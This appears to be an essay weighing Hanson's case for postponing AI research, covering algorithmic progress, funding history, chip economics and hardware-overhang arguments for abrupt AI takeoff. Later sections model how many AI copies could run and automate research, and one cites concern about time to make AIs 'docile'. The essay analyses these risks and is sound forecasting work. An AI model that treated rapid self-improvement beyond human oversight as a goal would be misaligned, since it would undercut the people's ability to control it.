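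To find the rest, the group trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million adjustable numbers to 29 million, and looked at how the error in predicting text fell as they used more compute. Both followed a curve of this form:

error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the Transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. Because its α is larger, the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

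The group then extended the curves to about 10^22 operations, the level that the trend among notable models reached in 2023, although that year's leading models used more. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers makes training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale add a factor of only 2.6. Together, these changes make training about 3,360 times more efficient. Counted in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

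These totals are uncertain. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, objects to "heroically extrapolating" from them over five orders of magnitude, although he thinks the scale of compute matters. Changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction can make the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves keep their measured value at 10^16 operations. The conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930, twice the current figure. These results may also understate the LSTM's performance, because few people have studied how to tune one for large scale. When the group dropped one standard setting from the older recipe, the LSTM's error on test text fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

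Research on small models can mislead, as happened with the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under that rule, a laboratory with 100 times the compute would make its model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 another group found that model size and data should grow about equally, which means roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Later studies traced the 2020 group's error partly to the small size of the models in its experiments.

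### Whether early researchers could have recognised the gains

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look modest or even harmful in a small experiment, so limits on compute can prevent its discovery. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found an example when they trained small language models at two sizes and tested techniques they expected to help mainly at large scale. These techniques made the smaller models worse than the ordinary design and matched it only as the models grew. Other techniques, which they expected to help at any scale, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5.

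The Transformer is a less clear case. Gundlach's 7.9-fold gain applies to a Transformer trained with about 10^15 operations. Counting one instruction as one operation, a 1,000-MIPS computer from 2000 would have taken about 12 days to train it, and an LSTM would have needed three months on the same machine to reach the same result. A researcher who had both designs could therefore have noticed the difference in 2000.

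Getting the designs is the difficult part, though. The MIT group used eight graphics processors for three days on its final experiments alone, which would have taken the computer of 2000 several hundred years. The smaller version of the original Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 operations, based on Sanderson and colleagues' figures, which would have taken that computer more than a century. The best rival on the same translation task had used 23 times as many operations.

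Even so, early researchers found some of the methods that depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues note that people may often discover such methods in small experiments and learn their full value only later. One of their examples is the mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given input. They trace the idea to 1991. It showed some use in language models in 2017, and DeepSeek used it in DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best models of its time with comparatively little compute. The Transformer also came from an experiment that was small by later standards. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, a notable model of 2023 took about 4,000 times as much compute.

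Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reverses this argument in Hanson's favour. If a method's advantage grows with compute, the method also becomes easier to discover, because even a poor version shows a clear gain. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a very badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, and a good one by 1,000. On this view, methods that depend on scale are worth little before the hardware arrives and are easy to recognise afterwards, which is what the second premise requires.

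Forethought's argument concerns recognition, but somebody must first think of building a Transformer and get it to run, which takes longer than the comparison suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of the published designs and text collections of 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better designs had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. But Patel and Han think the designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and data can no longer move between the chips fast enough. Researchers encounter these problems only on large machines, so they could not have solved them in 2000, and a field that waits has to work through them when the machines arrive.

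### What lasted

Backpropagation has kept its value best among general learning methods, since it is still the core of training more than fifty years after Linnainmaa's thesis. The statistical speech models of the 1970s lasted for decades before deep learning replaced them. Hand-built knowledge and features lost nearly all their value for long-term research, even where they had been useful in products for years.

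Theory needs little compute and doesn't wear out, but people have to pass it on. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s. Hooker writes that modern computing did not develop continuously from his work, and that engineers rediscovered ideas such as the stored program a century later, when they had the parts to build a computer. If she is right, Babbage's work was the kind of early research that Hanson wanted to skip.

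Datasets lasted when they were large enough for the next generation of machines. ImageNet was still useful six years after Li started it, and faster computers could not have replaced the people who labelled its pictures. Text collections became outdated faster. OpenWebText, the standard public collection of 2019 in Patel and Han's comparison, holds only about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and by 2025 better text had cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 12. A funder who waited would have got much of this text without paying for AI research, because people kept publishing on the web for other reasons.

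Early software tools lasted through their successors. Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun wrote a neural network simulator in 1988 that later became Lush, and similar tools followed, such as Torch in 2002. Machines built for LISP and Prolog, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, had no comparable successors.

Much of the work that lasted came from a small and unpopular group. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun describes the years after the mid-1990s as a black period in which others mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. So Hanson may have been right that a field can skip most of its early research and lose little. But a funder who followed his advice in the 1990s and kept only the most promising tenth of AI research would probably have cut neural networks first, because they looked like one of the less promising approaches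 on the computers of the time.

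## Whether money saved for later would buy more research

The argument for waiting also works only if the saved money keeps its value and eventually reaches AI researchers. Whether it keeps its value depends mostly on what the researchers need to buy, because computers have become far cheaper since 2000 but hiring people has not.

### What an investment made in 2000 would have bought

Suppose a funder invested $1 million in 2000 and took it out in 2012, the year of AlexNet. At 5% a year above inflation, the money would have grown by a factor of 1.05^12, or about 1.8. If the price of compute halved every two years, each dollar would also have bought 2^6, or 64 times as much compute, so the whole fund would have bought about 115 times as much. But if real wages rose by 1.5% a year, a year of a researcher's time would have cost 1.2 times as much, and the fund would have bought only 1.5 times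 as much of it.

Research needs both. Let c be the share of the budget that went on compute in 2000. If researchers need compute and labour in a fixed proportion, the fund could have paid for the original programme this many times over:

gain = 1.8 ÷ [c/64 + 1.2 × (1 − c)]

A group that spent a tenth of its budget on computers would have been able to buy 1.7 times as much research by waiting until 2012. A group that spent half, as in Moravec's 1998 sketch, where a workstation costs as much as a researcher, would have been able to buy 3 times as much. Free computers would hardly have raised these figures, because salaries would already have made up nearly the whole cost in 2012.

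The gain is larger if extra compute can partly replace researchers' time. When the elasticity of substitution is 1, a funder does best by keeping each input's share of spending constant, and the gain is 115^c × 1.5^(1−c).

| Share of compute in the budget | Gain, fixed proportion | Gain, elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 13 |

Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity ranged from about zero to well above 1, so we cannot tell from the data which column is closer to the truth. But the columns differ little in the top row, where a funder whose grants mostly pay salaries would have got roughly twice as much research but received it twelve years later.

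A 5% return is also optimistic for those years. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was at about the same level in October 2012 as in October 2000, and dividends roughly covered inflation. With no real return, the fund would still have bought 64 times as much compute, but about 16% less of a researcher's time. Rising pay for AI researchers also reduces how much of their time the fund can buy. If their real wages had grown by 5% a year, that growth would have cancelled out the 5% return.

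### British AI after the Lighthill report

Somebody also has to hold the money for twelve years and then give it to AI researchers. Britain's Science Research Council, which supported many sciences, had to decide in the early 1970s how much funding AI deserved. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for a report to help it judge requests for AI grants.

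In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) respected work on automating particular tasks, such as reading print, and on modelling the nervous system with computers. He was much more critical of the general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs that were supposed to connect the two. Some of his objections were about timing. Computers needed enormous capacity to hold even a slow conversation about coloured blocks on a table, so he thought the 1970s were too early to start work on programs that would teach whole subjects in ordinary language.

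Unlike Hanson, Lighthill did not expect better hardware to solve the main problem, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows very rapidly as a program has more facts to combine. If a program faces ten options at each step, planning one step further takes ten times the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can plan only three steps further. He wrote that in automatic theorem proving this growth quickly cancelled the benefit of faster machines. He also considered any speculation about the time after 2000 too uncertain to influence research decisions, and a council that followed this rule could not have saved money for AI research in 2012.

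Historians have found other motives behind the report. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar writes that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council steered him at the outset. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. The cuts that followed are therefore weak evidence about whether AI was short of hardware, but they show what can happen to a field when its funder loses interest.

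It is hard to say how much funding the Lighthill report itself cut, because it contains no costed recommendations and the published version leaves out Lighthill's comments on particular British projects. People have often blamed it for Britain's "AI winter", a sharp slowdown in AI research. *The Lighthill Devastation*, a chapter of a KubeDojo online course, calls the usual story of a death sentence "too blunt" and describes how AI came back into debates about industrial funding through the government's Alvey programme in the early 1980s.

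Some of the capacity needed rebuilding by then. In October 1982 two of the people Lighthill had consulted, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh, the centre of British AI. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university had reorganised the work and sidelined Donald Michie, its most prominent researcher. Lighthill was hardly neutral, but personal quarrels had also driven people away from Edinburgh, so the cuts did not cause every loss.

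Hanson's plan would have required the council to invest the refused grants and return them to AI with interest. Instead, supporters of AI had to argue for public money again a decade later. An endowed foundation could avoid this problem, but it would still have to find researchers. Someone who leaves AI for another career at 30 may not want to return at 42, and few people train as replacements when the field has few jobs.

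### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States tried spending early from 1983 to 1993, when DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative put about $1 billion into AI programs and, at the same time, into the fast computers they were supposed to run on. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* reviews at length Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the initiative.

Much of the plan depended on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules taken from human specialists. Existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 a second. Faster computers could provide the speed, but people still had to write the rules. MYCIN, an expert system of the early 1970s, had taken twenty person-years for 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped to speed up the writing, but writing rules never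 became practical on the necessary scale, so the expert systems could not make use of the fast computers when they arrived.

The programme's self-driving vehicle did not become useful either. Shadows, dirt on the road and low autumn sun on the tarmac confused its vision system. Engineers under pressure to succeed at public demonstrations wrote methods that worked only on roads, so they could not test the obstacle avoidance in a car park.

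Yet some of the money paid off. DART, a planning program, handled logistics for the Gulf War of 1991 and, according to Roland and Shiman, saved the Defense Department more than the whole initiative cost. A funder who waited until 2012 would not have had DART for that war. The initiative also supported statistical speech recognition, and its vehicles were forerunners of those in DARPA's later driverless-car races.

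Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed". In their view, an agency doing such basic research should develop a broad range of components and let others combine them. Gwern goes further, arguing that an organisation of DARPA's size usually can't make a technology work before its time and should look for neglected gaps in fields that are already moving. Gwern has the benefit of hindsight, since the success of neural networks makes expert systems look more hopeless than they did in 1983.

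### Spending the money on hardware

Two of the initiative's planners, Robert Cooper and Robert Kahn, disagreed about what makes technology advance. Cooper expected ambitious applications to drive advances in the technology, while Kahn thought better components would show which applications were possible. Roland and Shiman find Kahn's view more realistic in retrospect.

Cooper's view resembles a common reply to Hanson, that early users and researchers pay for the hardware everyone is waiting for. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2000 because AI developers are buying so many chips.

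Kahn's view leads to a different criticism of Hanson. If hardware is the obstacle, a funder could spend the money on better hardware now instead of investing it in unrelated companies. The best example from the initiative is MOSIS, a subsidised service that made experimental chips. Researchers e-mailed their designs and received working chips within two months. They paid only a few hundred dollars because MOSIS shared the cost of each batch among many projects. At its peak, in 1989, it made chips for 1,880 projects. Its users included the designers of the Geometry Engine, an early graphics chip, and of several experimental parallel computers.

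MOSIS may therefore have done more for neural networks than the money spent on expert systems, although the link is loose, since the games market did most to make graphics chips fast and cheap. The strategy also works only where funding is lacking. In 2000, an extra million dollars would have changed nothing for an established chip maker, but the same money could have let a few hundred students try out new designs.

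### Letting others go first

A funder can also wait for others to do the research and then copy it. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, show how well this can work. Many come from Chinese companies that own far less hardware than the leading American ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

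Even so, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. They compared the models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, scored 146 that December with about an eighth of the estimated training compute.

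The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in computer security skill. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the followers' present ability. The followers may need more or less time than that to reach the leaders' present ability.

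Whatever the exact figure, a developer who waits several months can save most of the training compute. Part of the saving may come from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Like other gains from catching up, distillation is available only while another developer is ahead.

A company that comes second also loses sales. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) judged that the newest open models could do many of the programming and office tasks that had brought Anthropic's sales to more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, four months of sales are about $22 billion. A follower would not have won all of those sales by arriving earlier, but even a small part of them would pay for a lot of compute. Academic researchers have a similar reason not to wait, because credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes it first.

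### Why companies buy chips that will soon be cheaper

Suppose an AI processor costs $30,000 today and the same performance will cost about $20,000 in a year, roughly what Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 implies. A company that waits a year saves about $10,000. It should buy now if the processor would earn more than that during the year, after electricity and other running costs.

Rental prices suggest that many customers are in this position. *The Shape of Compute Curve*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, discusses a remark by John Arnold, a member of Meta's board, that compute is "backwardated", meaning that buyers pay more for immediate delivery than for later delivery. Customers pay a steep premium to rent processors now rather than wait, although everyone expects them to get cheaper.

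Companies also worry about their rivals. Philipp Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told investors in 2024 that the risk of spending too little was dramatically greater for the company than the risk of spending too much. Pichai had to justify his budget to shareholders, so he had a reason to put it strongly. Brightman, an investor interviewed by Fortune (2026), thinks the big technology companies are in an arms race and lose more money the more hardware they buy. He compares them to supermarkets that must restock their shelves in a hurry.

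Brightman and Pichai can both be right. If each company buys chips mainly to stop its customers from going to the others, the purchases partly cancel out. The companies might all do better if they waited a year, but one that waited alone would lose customers. The early spending would then be wasteful in Hanson's sense, but his advice would be of no use to any single company.

Some companies compromise by buying some hardware now and keeping some money for better chips the next year. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), about half of the nearly $35 billion that Microsoft invested in one quarter of 2025 went on short-lived equipment such as processors, but the company was careful not to buy too many chips of one generation.

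### When to pay for research on the risks of AI

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued against early research on AI risk partly because savings grow. The savings example makes that reason look modest. This research consists largely of people thinking, so a fund invested in 2000 would have bought about 1.5 times as much of it in 2012. The philosopher Toby Ord assumed a similar rate in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he expected invested money to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades.

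Ord also shared Hanson's other reason, that people will know more later, and called the present lack of knowledge nearsightedness. Someone who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This is a guess, but a difference that large would far outweigh the return on any ordinary investment.

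However, Ord thought other kinds of work should come early. It is better to correct a wrong course sooner, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. The gains from recruiting others can also grow faster than money in a bank, and he thought an hour spent recruiting early might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also mentioned the serial bottleneck, but he was least certain about this reason and noted that examples from business involve delays of a couple of years at most. In his view, a funder in 2014 should have spent money building up the field and left most research on particular dangers until later.

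Hanson argued in the interview that people should build up a field "just before you want to use a field", and he thought advanced AI was at least a century away. He also feared that the public would stop listening if people raised the alarm too soon.

Hanson accepted that early work makes sense if AI might arrive suddenly. If the average wait is 200 years but the breakthrough is equally likely in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year and nearly 5% within ten years, so preparing now may be worthwhile. If AI advances through many small steps, people can see roughly how far they have come and prepare later. Hanson expected small steps, partly because most innovation happens that way. As evidence, he pointed out that in every academic field the most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. But citations measure how researchers divide credit, and a steady flow of papers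 could still lead to a sudden change in what machines can do.

Hanson's rule requires a forecast, and forecasts have changed a great deal since 2019. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. That range is too wide for anyone to tell when "just before" is. Ord advises preparing somewhat more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He also advises funding slow work, such as training researchers and founding new fields. His example is AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI. When he met Allan Dafoe, one of its founders, about ten years earlier, he did not know what the term meant. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners, and governments were asking for their help.

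## How late research produces a larger overhang

Hanson's proposal compares how much research a dollar buys today with how much it will buy later, but leaves out the overhang that builds up in the meantime. A larger overhang could make powerful AI arrive much more abruptly.

### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg made this argument in their 2010 talk, where they compared what would happen if hardware limited AI with what would happen if software did.

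In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg bases the argument on three premises. More hardware makes a finished AI more effective, because its owner can run it faster, enlarge it or run more copies. A human-level AI can do AI research, so a more effective one produces better AI sooner. And hardware keeps improving whether or not the software is ready.

If hardware is the last requirement for AI to be met, the first AI uses the full capacity of one of the world's largest computers. Its owners cannot run a second copy until they can afford twice as much hardware, which takes two years if compute doubles every two years. The AI may help to improve itself, but the supply of new hardware determines how fast it progresses.

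If software is the last thing missing, a hardware overhang has built up by the time it arrives. After twenty years, there is enough hardware to run about a thousand copies of the AI, and all of them can start doing AI research in the same week. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed, arguing that human brains think at a fixed rate, but an AI whose software took a long time to design might run far faster than a person from the start.

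AI can arrive early only if the software turns out to be fairly easy, and in that case spare hardware won't have had time to build up. People who expect the software to be easy should therefore expect an early, gradual transition, while those who expect it to be difficult should expect a late, sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

The transition could still be both late and gradual if AI needs a million times as much compute as the brain estimates suggest. Hardware would then still be the last missing requirement 40 years after the first computer to match those estimates. Software could also arrive late without much of an overhang if computers stopped improving soon after they became powerful enough.

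### What postponement adds

Sandberg's post does not mention Hanson's proposal, but the argument applies to it. Suppose that compute per dollar doubles every two years and that the research takes L years. R is the number of years between the date when one copy becomes affordable and the date when the research starts, and it is negative if the research starts first. When the software is ready, the same budget can run

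copies = 2^((R + L) ÷ 2)

If R + L is negative, the software is finished first, and the project waits for the hardware and begins with one copy.

For example, the hardware might become affordable in 2020 and the research might take 15 years.

| Research starts | Software ready | First copy runs | Copies affordable on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2015 | 2020 | 1 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1 |
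| 2010 | 2025 | 2025 | 6 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2035 | 181 |

The first five years of postponement do no harm here, because software finished sooner would have had no machine to run on yet. After that, every two years of delay double the overhang. Researchers can avoid an overhang only if they resume early enough to finish by the time the hardware arrives.

Hanson wanted to resume AI research when the hardware was good enough, so R is zero. Kaufman's anonymous researcher guessed that a field with good hardware would need ten to twenty years to repeat the history of AI. If that guess is right, Hanson's plan leads to an overhang of between 32 and about 1,000 copies.

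In the formula, research is equally quick on slow and fast machines, which favours an early start. An ordinary computer of 2000 would have needed decades to train AlexNet, so researchers could not have done all the work in advance. Part of the overhang may therefore be unavoidable.

The formula may also understate how quickly compute builds up. AI developers' compute has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, counting both cheaper chips and higher spending. At that rate, software that comes five years after adequate hardware would have an overhang of about 390 instead of 6. But companies would hardly keep buying AI chips this fast if most AI research had stopped.

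Sandberg expected a sudden transition to be dangerous. Most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough after decades of disappointing results, and there would be little time to make the AIs "docile." The first developer to succeed would also gain a large advantage, which would tempt everyone to neglect safety. Hanson's calculation includes none of these dangers, since it measures only how much research the money buys. He would probably consider them small, because he expected AI to advance in many small steps.

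Sandberg suggested nearly the opposite of waiting. If a late and sudden transition looked likely, he wanted researchers to try to remove the software obstacles now, although he presumed this would be very hard. Alternatively, they could speed up work on brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. He expected hardware to be the main limit on emulation, so an emulation would arrive with little computing power to spare. He admitted that this plan could also stall, because neuroscientists might not learn how to simulate a brain until long after computers were fast enough. He also mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that.

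### Whether weaker systems would come first

The best objection to Shulman and Sandberg's argument is that spare hardware does not produce a jump by itself. Any AI that becomes powerful by using the spare hardware will probably have a slightly worse predecessor that used the same hardware a little earlier. That predecessor may have had worse algorithms or training data, but it would already have been useful, and so would the one before it.

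Suppose that existing machines can run a million copies of an AI system that uses a finished method. If an earlier method needs a thousand times as much compute per copy, the same machines can run a thousand copies, and if it needs a million times as much, they can run only one. If researchers make the method ten times more efficient each year, the number of copies rises from one to a million over six years. This growth is very fast, but people can see it coming. If a single discovery makes the method a million times more efficient, the number rises from one to a million all at once. The size of the jump therefore depends on the largest single improvement in the software, and the overhang only sets an upper limit.

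Recent AI progress mostly supports the objection. Stockfish's gains were spread over eight years, most of the changes to language models that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small effects, and even the Transformer's advantage grew over several years as developers built larger models.

One reply is that some ideas are useful only when complete. An AI built before the crucial idea cannot use the spare hardware, while one built after it has the full advantage, so no slightly worse system appears first as a warning. People who expect this cite inventions that were possible years before anybody made them, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Such cases are rare, though, and few people were trying to improve suitcases, whereas many thousands of researchers are trying to improve AI.

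Even if software improves smoothly, a small improvement near the full automation of research can put a large amount of spare hardware to use. Suppose that AI can do a share f of the steps in a research project and people do the rest at their usual speed. Even with unlimited copies of the AI, the project can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 10 times when AI does 90% of the work and 100 times when it does 99%. If AI does all of it, the limit becomes how fast the machines can run the AI and its experiments. The earlier speed-ups would still give people some warning.

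Postponement also gives people less warning. In the earlier example of a chain of ten research steps, machines a hundred times as fast cut the time from five years to 20 months. Researchers who start late on fast machines would go through the weaker systems more quickly, so everyone else would have less time to learn from those systems.

### Why training leaves so much hardware free

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first AI would use the full capacity of the largest machine researchers could afford. This is true of training a neural network, but running the trained network takes far less computing power.

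A network with N adjustable numbers needs about 2N operations for each token it processes when it runs. It needs about 6N per token in training, because the computer also has to work out how to change each number. If training uses D tokens and lasts T seconds, the hardware must perform 6ND/T operations per second. A copy that processes v tokens per second needs 2Nv. Dividing one by the other gives

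copies = 3D ÷ (T × v)

The number of copies of a model that its training hardware can run does not depend on the size of the network, because a larger network needs proportionally more computation per token both in training and in use. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, and each copy then writes 13 tokens a second, or about ten words. The training hardware can run about 350,000 copies, provided it works as efficiently as it did in training.

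Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a similar estimate, probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at ten words a second. It forecasts many millions within a few years as models grow.

Earlier estimates put the number of copies of a future human-level system in the tens or hundreds of millions, including one in 2022 by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of 300,000 copies for GPT-4 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it.

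The hardware used to train an AI can run copies of it afterwards, so much of the abruptness that Shulman and Sandberg associated with late software would come with early software too. Waiting still increases the number of copies, because a developer who can afford more hardware than the training run needed can use the rest to run more.

### How many workers that would be

A copy that writes ten words a second may not do the work of one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates how much human work a given amount of computing power could do.

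The calculation starts with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 processors. About 44% of them, or 480,000, run finished models. Epoch AI assumes that these processors reach 5 to 30% of their top speed and perform about 10^25 operations a day. It also assumes that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. This comes to 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages people send to ChatGPT, gives about 20 trillion, and combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion.

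The next step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work, which Epoch AI does in two ways. The first assumes that people think at 380 words a minute. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed, in tests by the research group METR, for software tasks that take people an hour.

| Method | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
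| Software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. If OpenAI also used its training and research processors to run models, the central figure would rise to about 16 million. These workers were limited to tasks GPT-5 could do, so they could not have replaced 7 million employees.

Epoch AI also divides the same computing power by 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the brain, and gets about 100,000 workers. It calls this 500 times smaller than its main estimate, although the two figures differ by a factor of about 70. Either way, someone who predicted the overhang from estimates of the brain's computing power, as people did in 2010, would have predicted a much smaller one than Epoch AI's main estimate.

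A newer estimate covers the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research, AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open models.

However, the first AI to match human experts might need much more compute to run. Models often do better when they have more time to reason, so developers may first reach expert level by using a lot of compute on each task. Forethought gives the example of an AI that must think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. In that case, the early period would look more like Sandberg's gradual transition, with compute as the limit.

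That period might be short. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. If the cost of expert-level work fell at the same rate, a developer with enough hardware for 3,000 experts could run about 40,000 after a year and 500,000 after two. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips rather than better software, so a developer using hardware it already owns would gain somewhat less.

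### A method that nobody has found yet

Some researchers expect a far larger overhang because they think human-level AI will come from a new method, not from language models. Their main evidence is that humans invented farming, science and rockets with essentially one brain design, which has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. Neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns, but these researchers expect somebody to eventually find a comparable learning method that needs very little compute. One guess is that a single gaming graphics card could both train an AI of human ability and run it at human speed.

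If that is right, the hardware for a huge number of copies already exists. People who hold this view also expect little warning. Language models learn quickly by imitating human text, but a method without this shortcut would have to reach human understanding from nothing. It would look useless for a long time, and most of the difficult research would be done before it impressed anyone. Getting from there to AI far beyond human ability might take two years or less, and no more than 30 person-years of research.

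In response to the objection about weaker systems, proponents of the overhang argument say that anyone who expects steady progress has to name an obstacle that is slow to remove. An obstacle that researchers can remove quickly would not slow the transition, and the proponents cannot see what a slower one would be once researchers understand the basic method.

The guess about the graphics card is bold but not absurd. The RTX 4090 performs about 80 trillion operations per second, roughly a twelfth of the brain estimate that Epoch AI uses. Memory is a bigger problem, since the card has only about a four-thousandth of what Moravec thought the brain needed. Any guess that a program could need much less computing power or memory than the brain also depends on how inefficient the brain is, and people disagree about that. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects the claim that the brain is inefficient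 and calls Yudkowsky's case for it overconfident.

A large overhang could arise even if AI programs were only as efficient as the brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, thirty years of human life come to about 10^24 operations. A laboratory with enough computing power for a training run of 10^27 operations could train about a thousand AIs that learn as efficiently as people do. It matters more whether anyone finds a learning method this efficient before language models take over most of the same work. If language models are already doing that work, the new method will replace them rather than introduce capable AI to a world that has none.

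This view is the least favourable to Hanson's proposal. Researchers looking for a new method mostly work with small models on ordinary machines, so faster hardware wouldn't help them much. A funder who waited would gain almost nothing, while the overhang kept growing.

### If compute remains the limit

Other writers think compute will remain scarce even after AI can do research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that automated researchers would run on the same chips as the experiments they design. If experiments are the bottleneck, a laboratory should run copies of an AI researcher only if their ideas are better than those of the best people. Otherwise, it should use all its chips for experiments.

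How much this matters depends on how much computing power the copies need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human speed. The copies would use 6% of the company's compute, while experiments would use 35%. On those figures, running the copies would take little compute away from experiments. But the copies might still spend most of their time waiting for results, and nobody knows how well thinking can replace experiments, so it is hard to say how much they would achieve.

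Sandberg's claim that new hardware sets the pace of an early transition also leaves out improvements in software. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month on hardware that never changes. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the one before. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

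Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research is just above that line, but its margin of error includes both outcomes. Even if each doubling of research produced only 0.7 doublings of efficiency and the first took a month, Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. An AI that arrived with no spare hardware could therefore free some up by reducing the computing power it needs to run.

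Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how physical limits would affect progress from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He uses a ratio like the one that defines an overhang: the compute that existing infrastructure supports, divided by the compute that human-level AI needs, on the day the software would be ready. He assumes that the more advanced AI needs 100 times as much compute and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. In his main example, software alone would take about 12 years to make this advance. He chose these values as illustrations rather than estimates.

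The table gives the times that follow from his assumptions if the AI always advances as far as software and hardware both allow. When the ratio is 8, compute never limits the software. When it is 2, compute runs short between the two levels, and when it is 0.75, the lack of compute delays reaching both.

| Available ÷ required compute | Delay to human-level AI | Time from there to the advanced AI |
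|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 12 years |
| 2 | none | 16 years |
| 0.75 | 1 year | 18 years |

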